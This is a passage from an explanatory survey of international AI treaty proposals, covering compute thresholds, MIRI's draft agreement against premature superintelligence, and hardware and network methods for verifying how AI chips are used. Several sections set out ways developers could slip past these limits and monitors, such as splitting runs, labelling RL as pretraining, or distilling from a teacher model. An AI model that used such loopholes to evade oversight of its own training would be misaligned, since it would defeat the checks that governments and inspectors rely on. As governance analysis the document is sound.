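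Petrie and others propose an enforcement method that could supply part of the record Aguirre's rule needs. The secure processor in a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, described earlier, would issue a digital receipt with every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the total. A fine-tuned model's total would automatically include both its fine-tuning and its pretraining, because its receipts would lead back through both.

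The receipts accompany results inside the machine, such as gradients and pieces of the model. Text from a teacher model could arrive as an ordinary file with no receipt, so the computation behind it could not be traced. The hardware also needs several years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could evade a cap on individual chips by splitting a large run into many small ones, so inspectors would need to link the records of separate machines.

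Some of the paper's methods would affect inference, even though the paper doesn't cap it. Under offline licensing, each chip gets a fixed budget of operations and stops, or slows severely, when the budget runs out. A budget of 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 12 days, whether the chip was used for training or inference. An authority that refused to renew licences would halt existing products along with new training runs, unless the chips could distinguish between the two. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could introduce a simple version through software updates within a year, though a well-equipped opponent might tamper with it.

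Model locking restricts where a finished model can run. The chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training, and an oversight body would have to issue a key before the developer could release the model. The developer could still test and use the model on its own premises without a key, so coding agents and most other internal inference could continue. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking does not prevent misuse by the developer.

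They would use capability tests to keep the threshold up to date, lowering it when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models had needed. Reasoning models complicate this because they can reach the same score with less training by using more inference. The testers would have to fix the amount of inference allowed per question, or they would mistake longer answers for more efficient training.

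### A treaty that leaves the definition open

The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. For the full version, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Besides the 2023 treaty drafts, the review covers a scheme by Trager and others with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed 10²⁵ FLOP, along with criteria based on the number of parameters and on whether developers expected capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Cass-Beggs and others used risk levels instead of a compute threshold, and would ban development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist.

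Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that requires a compute threshold but leaves its level to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to calculate the threshold, revise it when necessary, and could add other measures. Public auditors with access to a model's internal workings would test any model above the threshold at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty makes no exemption for an international laboratory.

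The advantage is that the definition can change without a new treaty. In 2023, an institute could reasonably have counted only pretraining. After o1, it could have added RL and its rollouts within weeks, while governments bound by a fixed text would have had to renegotiate. The audits can also detect gains that counting operations would miss, such as those from a short but effective round of fine-tuning.

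The disadvantage is that governments would sign without knowing how much they had agreed to restrict. Two institutes might also calculate the same model's compute differently. This matters because Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty must include both the United States and China. When they wrote, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement doubted that countries leading in AI would give up their lead, and pointed to recent signs that the United States had become less willing to bind itself.

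The treaty also depends on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a question can substantially change a model's score, and that the UK's institute does not consider current tests good enough to certify a system as safe. For a reasoning model, the result also depends on how much computation the auditors let it use, so a model that passes when limited to short answers might fail when allowed longer ones.

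The treaty sets no separate limit on inference. Cloud companies would report how much computation each customer used, but these totals, like the electricity records discussed earlier, would not distinguish training from inference. The institutes' power to pause covers development, so they would have no clear authority to stop a released model from running, even if later tests showed that longer reasoning had made it dangerous.

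## Late 2025: a draft with a separate limit on post-training

Aguirre's rule counted post-training as part of one large total, and Scholefield and colleagues left government safety institutes to decide how to treat it. In September 2025, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set a separate limit on post-training. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, but people could keep running the models they already had.

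MIRI's text first appeared as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In November, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a revised text and a long commentary. One of the researchers, Aaron Scher, had co-written the 2024 study of verification methods. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026.

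### What changed between the versions

The limits on computation are the same in all three documents. Most of the changes concern who applies them.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, usually by majority vote | United States and China, by consensus |
| Approval of runs above 10²² FLOP | Automatic after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
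| Training methods allowed above 10²² FLOP | No list | Only those on an approved list |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the council | Granted by the technical body, subject to veto |

The approved list, which MIRI calls the AI Technique Whitelist, restricts which post-training methods developers can use. Under the November text, a developer could not use a new, more efficient form of reinforcement learning (RL) in any run above 10²² FLOP, even one well below the post-training limit.

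In both versions, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A majority of the council can keep a lower threshold in force under the September version, while either the United States or China can block it under the November version. If a new kind of post-training proved dangerous, the November version would therefore keep a lowered limit in place beyond 30 days only if both countries accepted it.

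### What counts as training

Article II of MIRI's September draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. The definition also covers large searches for good training settings, as long as they update parameters. By contrast, Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty did not define "develop", the word its thresholds depended on.

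The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters on large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task or field. Post-training is any training run after that. The draft also counts all training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training, so a company could not resume pre-training an old model on another trillion tokens and claim the higher limit for pre-training.

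Article II also requires developers to count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Chips perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, but each 8-bit operation still counts in full, so a developer cannot fit a larger run under the limit by using a less precise format. The rule also avoids the problem with the 32-bit definition in Miotti and Wasil's draft.

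Running a model does not optimise its parameters, so ordinary inference falls outside the definition of training altogether.

### Three limits on training and one on chips

A later revision of the November text removes the numbers from Article IV, which regulates training, and gives the thresholds names.

| Threshold | FLOP | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | At 40% of full speed |
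|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No post-training | 73 days | 6 months |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No training of any kind | 2 years | 5 years |

The full-speed times assume that the chips work in 16-bit format. MIRI also gets 7.3 days and two years, but assumes 8-bit format at half of peak speed. The results match because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit.

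By the 6N rule, a developer could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on about 17 billion tokens without seeking approval. The hospital that adapts a model to read scans, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would be far below the Monitored Threshold. Post-training of the 100-billion-parameter model would have to stop at about 170 billion tokens, and pretraining at about 1.7 trillion. The earlier example pretraining run, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be six times the pretraining limit.

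The fourth limit, on hardware, would require states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and accept monitoring there. MIRI compares a cluster of that size, whose chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if they have fast connections, or if their owner has networked them to work on one job. Under the last criterion, chips that generate rollouts in one city belong to the same cluster as the chips that use those rollouts for training in another, however slow the link between them.

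The November report gives two reasons for choosing 16 chips. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect hobbyists, and a lower number would be hard to enforce, since even clusters of 100 may be difficult to find. MIRI adds that the number might have to be lowered to eight. A note in the September draft implies that eight is the limit the book had called clearly safe.

MIRI's other reason is that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, which is long enough to make a secret run impractical. This argument is much weaker for post-training than for pretraining. The same chips, which nobody would be monitoring, could reach the post-training limit in 73 days, or in six months at a more realistic speed. The run would still be illegal, but the state would probably have to learn of it from a whistleblower or the chip seller.

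### Why the thresholds are so low

The Strict Threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in Miotti and Wasil's moratorium, and a training run of that size costs about a million dollars. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, in 2023, and by 2025, as MIRI notes in its summary, developers had trained about 30 models above that level. Even DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, would have been too large to train under the agreement.

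In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers can predict how far a model's pretraining loss will fall as they add computation, but these predictions assume fixed algorithms and data, both of which keep improving. Someone would also have to work out what a given loss means for the model's abilities. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

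MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after the draft. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and it thinks the recent trend is faster. At the estimated rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after one or two years what took 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. The limit is therefore less severe than it first looks, and a developer at the Strict Threshold might build a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1.

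The same trend explains why MIRI's agreement also restricts research on algorithms. If the computation needed for a particular model fell by a factor of three a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in a little over four years, which would put the run below the Monitored Threshold. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a fixed limit on computation would not remain effective that long if algorithms kept improving.

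MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are a gamble. They rest on the assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods available when the agreement begins, or with 10²² FLOP using methods developed illegally afterwards. The research rules reduce the risk from illegally developed methods, but an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

One reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶, and expected politicians to reject a limit so far below anything regulators consider dangerous. The reader sympathised with MIRI and suspected that governments had chosen their numbers because they were politically feasible. MIRI agreed and said it hoped to contribute the safety analysis. The comparison is imperfect because the EU and California use their thresholds to decide who must report and manage risks,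 while MIRI's 10²⁴ limit is a prohibition. The closer equivalent in MIRI's draft is its 10²² threshold, which is a thousandth of the EU's.

Another reader raised the more difficult problem that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence, in which case one H100 could do it in about 27 hours. No government could prevent that, so the reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on preventing it. MIRI's report concedes much of this. It says that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked. MIRI proposes stopping the research before then. If the necessary algorithm already exists or somebody discovers it in secret, the agreement fails, even with lower FLOP limits.

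### Whether rollouts count

Reinforcement learning clearly counts as training under Article II, but the definition doesn't specify whether all the computation in an RL run counts, including the rollouts, or only the computation that updates the parameters.

Suppose a developer uses RL to improve a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model generates 500 billion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains on the best 100 billion.

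| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Updating the parameters | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²² |
| Total | | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The run uses 60% of the post-training limit if only the updates count, and 160% if the rollouts count as well.

The broader reading is more natural because Article II defines a training run as a process, and the process of reinforcement learning includes making the attempts. In self-play, another of the listed examples, a model mostly plays games and is updated afterwards. A lawyer for the developer could reply that generating text "optimizes" nothing, and that the same work on the same chips would be inference if it were done for a paying customer.

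At this ratio of five tokens generated for each token trained on, the narrow reading would allow about 2.7 times as much RL as the broad one. At the ratio from the customer-service experiment, it would allow nearly nine times as much. The narrow reading would also encourage developers to generate more attempts and keep fewer, since the extra attempts would not count toward the limit.

The developer would have to declare this run under either reading, because both totals are above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would see the code before the run began and could settle the question then, but without a rule to follow, they might settle it differently for an American company and a Chinese one. A mistake could be serious, because the September draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows states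 to respond to such attempts with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

One sentence in Article II could fix this by counting every rollout generated for a training run, wherever the chips are and whether or not the developer keeps the result. The sentence should also cover the reference model that some RL methods use.

It would not cover distillation, where the developer may have no training run in mind when the teacher model generates its text. For example, a company could train a new 10-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens generated by an old model with a trillion active parameters, which anyone may legally run. The training takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the Monitored Threshold, so the company needs no approval. The teacher's inference, which doesn't count toward the threshold, takes 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 33 times as much as the training.

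Aguirre's rule would have added the compute used for both the teacher's inference and its original training to the student's total. MIRI needs such a rule less, because the teacher is already legal and the student will usually be weaker. Distillation becomes a concern for MIRI if developers can repeat it to build models better than the first teacher, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Inspectors would see the training data for larger runs and could refuse permission.

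### Whether successive runs add up

Article IV limits "any training run" and "any post-training run". It does not specify how the limits apply when a developer completes one permitted run and starts another on the same model.

Read literally, the text allows this any number of times. A company with 1,000 H100s in a monitored facility could post-train a model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in about two and a half hours at full speed. A hundred such runs would take less than eleven days and use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the post-training limit. The company would not have to report any of them under Article IV.

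Inspectors at the facility would presumably notice, and they could argue that the hundred runs were really one. The definition gives them some support, because it counts the many trials in a large search over training settings as a single training run and includes curriculum training, in which a developer trains a model in planned stages. In the main text of the November report, MIRI describes its limits as applying to "total training FLOP". The November version also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. But all of this would require inspectors to prove that the developer had planned the series in advance, which would be hard if the company said it had merely been dissatisfied with each result.

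The agreement lets people keep models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If MIRI's limit counted all of a model's past computation, as the EU's does, these models would already be over the threshold, and the hospital could not fine-tune one at all. A separate limit on post-training avoids this.

The rule that seems to fit MIRI's purpose would cap an old model's total post-training after the agreement takes effect at 10²³ FLOP. The count would carry over to any copy, so a second company could not start from zero with a model the first had already improved. For a new model, pretraining and post-training together would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the current draft, a new model could receive 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and then another 10²³ of post-training, because Article II treats them as separate runs.

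### New models or only old ones

Article II defines post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining. By that definition, the limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to every model. In the commentary on Article IV, however, MIRI explains that the limit is meant to apply to AIs from before the agreement. The May 2026 summary repeats the limit without that qualification.

Suppose a company trains a new reasoning model from scratch. If the definition governs, the company can use at most 10²³ FLOP for RL after pretraining. If the commentary governs, only the general limit of 10²⁴ applies, and the company can use up to ten times as much. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, so ten times as much RL could greatly change what the new model can do.

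A tribunal would normally follow the article over the commentary, but the company would have another way to avoid the post-training limit. Article II defines pretraining to include "reinforcement-based optimization" done before the developer adapts the model to a task or field. A company could therefore mix RL on a wide variety of problems into the first training run and call it all pretraining, up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors might object that mathematics and programming are particular tasks, but a developer who used hundreds of different tasks could reasonably argue that the training was general.

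The company could not do this with an old model, because any training of an old model counts as post-training. The lower limit is therefore reliable only for the models the commentary mentions. If MIRI wants to restrict RL on new models too, it needs a definition based on what the training does, since developers can easily change the order of the stages.

The limit matters most for the older models, because they include the most capable models in the world and would remain the most capable if the agreement worked. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, an allowance of 10²³ is 1% of the original computation, and for one trained with 10²⁶ it is 0.1%. Pistillo and Villalobos cited a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with an amount in this range. Leading models have already had a lot of post-training, so a further 10²³ FLOP may add less than that method did. Still, using the allowance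 is probably the easiest legal way to raise capabilities above their level when the agreement began.

In the commentary, MIRI says the separate limit is meant to cover older AIs. That purpose would have made sense in 2023 as well, so the limit does not show that MIRI was responding mainly to reasoning models. Elsewhere in the report, MIRI cites reasoning models as an early sign that developers may need less training computation in future. It adds that a major discovery that made better use of fine-tuning or inference would endanger the agreement and might come with little warning.

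### Inference under Article VII

No article limits how much inference anyone may run. Companies could continue to offer existing versions of ChatGPT and similar products, as well as new models trained within the limits. This is the main difference from Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which had the same threshold but would have prohibited using or even keeping a model above it.

Article VII would require states to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared facility, to make sure nobody used the chips there for prohibited activities such as large training runs. The methods could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and reruns of some of the declared work to check the operator's account of it. In November, MIRI added the possibility of equipment that would let the council disable chips remotely.

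The technical body could also restrict how the chips operate. It could slow the connections between them, lower their computing speed or memory bandwidth, or limit the number formats they use. MIRI favours slowing the connections to separate training from inference, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections than inference does. But rollouts are text and can leave through a slow connection, as the earlier arithmetic for Scher and Thiergart's design showed, so a facility restricted in this way could still do most of the computation for an RL run.

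A limit on computing speed would restrict inference directly. Aguirre's speed cap was meant to limit what a running model could do, but in MIRI's draft such a limit is meant to distinguish "permitted inference from prohibited training". Article VII would probably not give a technical body the authority to ration inference for its own sake.

The article's strongest power applies when the technical body decides that it cannot verify how a facility uses its AI hardware. The operator must then power the hardware down, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. This is the only rule in the draft that could stop ordinary inference with a legal model. It could apply widely at first, because MIRI describes verification research as being at an early stage. For the first years, MIRI proposes stationing inspectors at the facilities until better technology is ready.

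The November changes to the council make this power less certain. Either the United States or China can now veto the technical body's decisions, so each could apparently protect its own data centres from a shutdown. In September, no single country had a veto. MIRI defends the change by arguing that neither country would join an agreement it could not control. That may be true, but if one country used its veto this way, the other would have to tolerate unverified chips or leave the agreement.

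### Why MIRI left inference alone

MIRI wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI and give countries a reason to join, so member states could keep using their chips, while other states could not buy any. MIRI also considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which would force anyone who broke the agreement to build new factories first. It decided that the extra delay was not clearly worth the loss, because inspectors could track the chips and verify how people used them.

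Inference is also harder to police than training. Inspectors can look for signs of training to find out whether a facility is creating a new model, but they have to understand an existing model's output to know whether it is doing something dangerous. MIRI's report gives the example of research that advances the creation of superintelligence. Some companies already monitor their models for requests about biological weapons, but MIRI did not know how thorough this monitoring was or whether it would still work for more capable systems.

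MIRI thought such inspections were not yet necessary. It wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence substantially.

The agreement does restrict some uses of inference indirectly. Article VIII prohibits certain AI research, and nothing suggests that a company could avoid the ban by having a model do the research. Article VII refers to prohibited activities in general and gives large-scale training as its example. MIRI goes further in the May 2026 summary, writing that facilities must be able to confirm that their chips do not perform prohibited "training or research". Taken literally, this would require inspectors to read what coding agents write, the kind of check that MIRI had called difficult six months earlier.

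The draft is also unclear about research that improves inference. The September definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The list in the November version mentions methods for training general-purpose systems, but MIRI's commentary extends the restriction to inference algorithms. A better way of searching through a model's answers could make old models more capable without any training. Under the commentary, research into such a method could be illegal, although anyone who already had it could use it freely.

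Article XIII provides some protection. The technical body would test models trained under the agreement and watch for new techniques, including prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. The body could then propose lower thresholds, but a lower training threshold would not restrict an old model that has just become more capable.

### When limits on training would no longer be enough

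MIRI says its approach would stop working once a developer had trained an AI that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or one that could substantially automate AI development. The second kind could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. In either case, governments would have to control inference as well as training. MIRI warns that controls on inference would be more invasive than anything in its draft, and doesn't describe them.

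This condition is harder to apply than a FLOP threshold. "Substantially" could mean that AI doubles the speed of research or that it replaces the researchers, and MIRI gives no measurement a government could use to determine which stage AI had reached. Most of the evidence would also be inside AI companies, in records of what their coding agents do and how much faster the work goes.

MIRI thought the condition might be met soon. In explaining its thresholds, it mentioned anecdotal evidence that AI was starting to speed up development significantly inside the companies. It thought AI might plausibly carry out frontier research on its own within a couple of years, and noted OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also expected an agreement to need one or two years to take effect. By MIRI's estimates, the assumption behind not limiting inference might fail at about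 the time the agreement began.

Delay is also a problem because the draft treats every model that exists on the starting date as an old model. Companies that expected an agreement would have a reason to finish their largest training runs before that date. Article I would prohibit anyone from deploying a superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that could automate much of AI research but did not meet that definition would remain legal to run, on as many chips as its owner could declare.

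## 2025 and 2026: verification moves from training runs to all chip use

Article VII of MIRI's draft would require operators to power down any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. The amount of ordinary inference that could continue would therefore depend on how well inspectors could tell what chips were doing. Shavit's 2023 design covered part of this problem by tracing a model back to its training run. Later researchers have tried to account for everything a data centre computes, including the answers it sends to customers.

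Two long reports extended verification from training runs to all chip use in July 2025, two months before MIRI's first draft. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, examines how states could check rules on large-scale AI work without stealing each other's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers a wider range of possible agreements.

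### Rules for deployment as well as development

The main example that Baker and colleagues give is a rule requiring developers to test future frontier models for how much they help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and confirm this with further tests, before deploying the model widely. The rule contains no FLOP limit. To check compliance, an inspector has to know which model the developer tested, whether the results are genuine, and whether the model now serving customers is the same one.

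Baker and colleagues argue that the choice of rule affects verification less than one might expect. Inspectors must nearly always start by establishing which models, data and code the chips used. They can then run whatever test the treaty requires, such as checking whether training stayed within a compute limit. They also warn that proving a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't show that the limit was a good one, which applies to every draft in this field.

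Harack and colleagues sort agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for AI emergencies, and regulating AI under shared rules. They think inspectors could already verify a pooled project, but not rules on what data centres compute. They expect that five years of serious effort would make such rules verifiable. They are much less hopeful about verification for AI-enabled weapons.

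Their regulation family divides data-centre work into training, fine-tuning and inference, any of which a treaty could regulate. A different organisation may be responsible for each stage. Rules on training can't separate legitimate uses from criminal ones, because a security tester and a criminal may ask a model the same question about breaking into a computer. Allowing one use and forbidding the other requires a rule on inference and some knowledge of the circumstances. Inspectors can also use a later stage to check an earlier one. If a treaty forbids certain training data, for instance, they can test the finished model for abilities it could have learned only from that data.

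The three-stage chain fits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning (RL), which mixes inference with parameter updates. If a treaty had separate rules for fine-tuning and inference, the same RL run would fall under both.

The two groups also differ on how small an activity the rules should cover. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. At full speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days. They would pass MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 14 hours, so Baker's scheme would miss much of the post-training that MIRI wants to prohibit. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well. This assumption is safer for a treaty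 with a low limit on post-training, but verification would cost more.

### Accounting for a data centre's computation

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking declared and undeclared computation. For declared computation, inspectors verify that models and their outputs came from the computation the operator describes, and that the models, data and code have the properties the treaty requires. For undeclared computation, they verify that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody is hiding other data centres. The important addition is the check on outputs. Shavit's inspectors checked where a set of parameters came from, and these inspectors would also check whether a particular model wrote a particular text.

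Harack and colleagues propose a method that relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string, such as a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. While the chips work, trusted equipment would produce commitments to the code, parameters and data involved. The operator would later send the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the data matched the commitments and then test it against the rules. The inspectors would learn the result without seeing the operator's model or revealing their tests to the operator.

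The commitments could come from the chips themselves or from new networking equipment. Recent AI chips, including the H100, have "confidential computing" features that let a chip prove what code it ran while keeping the data hidden. The networking equipment could commit to all the traffic that passes through it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown.

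Baker and colleagues describe a second way to account for all chip use, based on physical measurements. A secure set of computers would repeat samples of the declared work to check the declarations. Inspectors would then add up the computation the declared work needed and compare it with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. If the sensors indicated 100 units of computation and the verified declarations accounted for 95, the operator would have to explain the other five. Scher and Thiergart's register of chip activity worked on a similar principle.

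This accounting is one of six layers of verification in the paper, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. The first layer uses security features inside the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, namely sensors and network taps that copy the data moving between chips. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could set up the human layers fairly quickly, but nobody knows how much they would reveal. The technical layers could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues don't expect them to hold up against a determined state until researchers make substantial progress.

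Both schemes could in principle separate RL from ordinary inference, because commitments can prove that two pieces of data are identical. Suppose a model writes a million answers in one data centre and a developer trains on them in another. If both sites have committed to the text, inspectors' computers could match the training data to the earlier output, even months later, and count those answers as rollouts. Discarded rollouts would have no match in the training data, so a treaty that counted them would have to make developers declare them, as with Shavit's transcripts.

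### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a network device that would sit on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all data passing in either direction and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

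Much of the design addresses the operator's fear that the device will leak secrets to the inspectors and the inspectors' fear that the operator has tampered with it. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without any electronics, let both sides watch what the device sends. The operator can recompute each hash and confirm that the device has sent nothing else. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. As a result, neither side has to trust a processor that the other has built.

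Inspectors would need to examine very little of the traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks find at least one false record 96% of the time, however many records there are. The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections.

The operator has to store much more. Cankaya and colleagues' large case is a cluster of 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. They estimate that the packaging around each token sent to a customer adds about 200 bytes, which comes to 80 gigabytes a second, or almost seven petabytes a day. They consider the cost of storing this data negligible compared with the cost of the data centre.

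Nobody has yet tested the complete device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built hardware that does part of the job at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Others would still have to repeat the recorded computations to confirm them and decide whether they were allowed, and both are large tasks.

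Whether these records would reveal RL depends on whether the run is split across clusters. If one cluster generates rollouts and another trains on them, the text crosses a monitored link at both ends and inspectors can trace it. Bandwidth limits miss this case. But if the same cluster does both, the rollouts never reach the boundary, and the record would contain only the tasks that went in and whatever came out at the end. Cankaya and colleagues are working separately on taps for the links inside a data centre, which could capture more of such a run.

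### Repeating an answer exactly

A record of inputs and outputs is useful only if inspectors can check that the declared model produced the outputs from the inputs. They can run the model again on the same inputs, but the second result often differs slightly. Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A large model performs these additions in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware and software. An inspector who gets a near match can't be sure whether the difference comes from rounding or a false declaration.

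Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this variation is predictable. Two widely used inference programs gave exactly the same results every time, provided the conditions were the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. For everything else, an operator would have to record five facts:

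- the type of chip
- the exact parameters of the model
- how the operator divided the model among several chips
- the versions of the software
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these normally changes while a model is running, and it takes one number per step to record.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so inspectors would not need the same hardware as the operator. It reproduced calculations from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without error, including 71 million intermediate values in the attention part of the model for a text of 4,000 tokens. The program also matched the other main part of the model on four types of NVIDIA chip.

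Checking a sample this way is cheap. For 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this much arithmetic in a day, but that imitating the rounding as well would take at least 30.

The number of samples should depend on the treaty's limit. At full speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A false declaration covering a thousandth of that would involve 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice MIRI's post-training limit. To catch a false declaration of 10²³ FLOP with the same 96% probability, inspectors would need about 8,300 samples, assuming that each record represents the same amount of computation. Checking that many is still feasible. But sampling tests only existing records, so inspectors would also need a measured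 total, like the one in Baker's accounting, to detect unrecorded computation.

The experiments covered inference, not training. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer predictable methods because they make training more stable. Exact repetition would still help inspectors recognise the rollouts in an RL run. As with Shavit's snapshots, the clue is that the model keeps changing, and repeating the calculations would confirm which version produced each text. Distillation would give inspectors no such clue, because the teacher model never changes.

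### Checking declared work from a chip's electric current

Inspectors may be able to learn something useful without seeing any of the operator's data. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a very small language model (168 million parameters) in 62 runs.

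In this method, the operator declares what the chip will do, and inspectors record the current while it does that work. Here the declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A program learns what the current looks like during this work and then flags any five-second window that looks different, so it needs no examples of training. Earlier experiments in 2026 used classifiers that learned from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did worse on some kinds of training missing from their examples.

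The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating tokens, as declared. In a test of continuous monitoring, the program raised an alarm only after flagging three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

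If that false-alarm rate held for 10,000 separately monitored chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson did not test several chips at once. The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also thin. The alarm threshold was 0.629 on the program's scale, and one training run included a window that scored only 0.658.

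The method also depends heavily on good recordings of the declared work. Short recordings from a single day led the program to flag 29% of token generation on other days. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the program flagged all prompt reading. That mistake is easy to notice, but some faulty recordings caused the program to miss training without raising unusual alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training to confirm that the program still flags it.

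An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing would trigger one, and a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded every update did trigger one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

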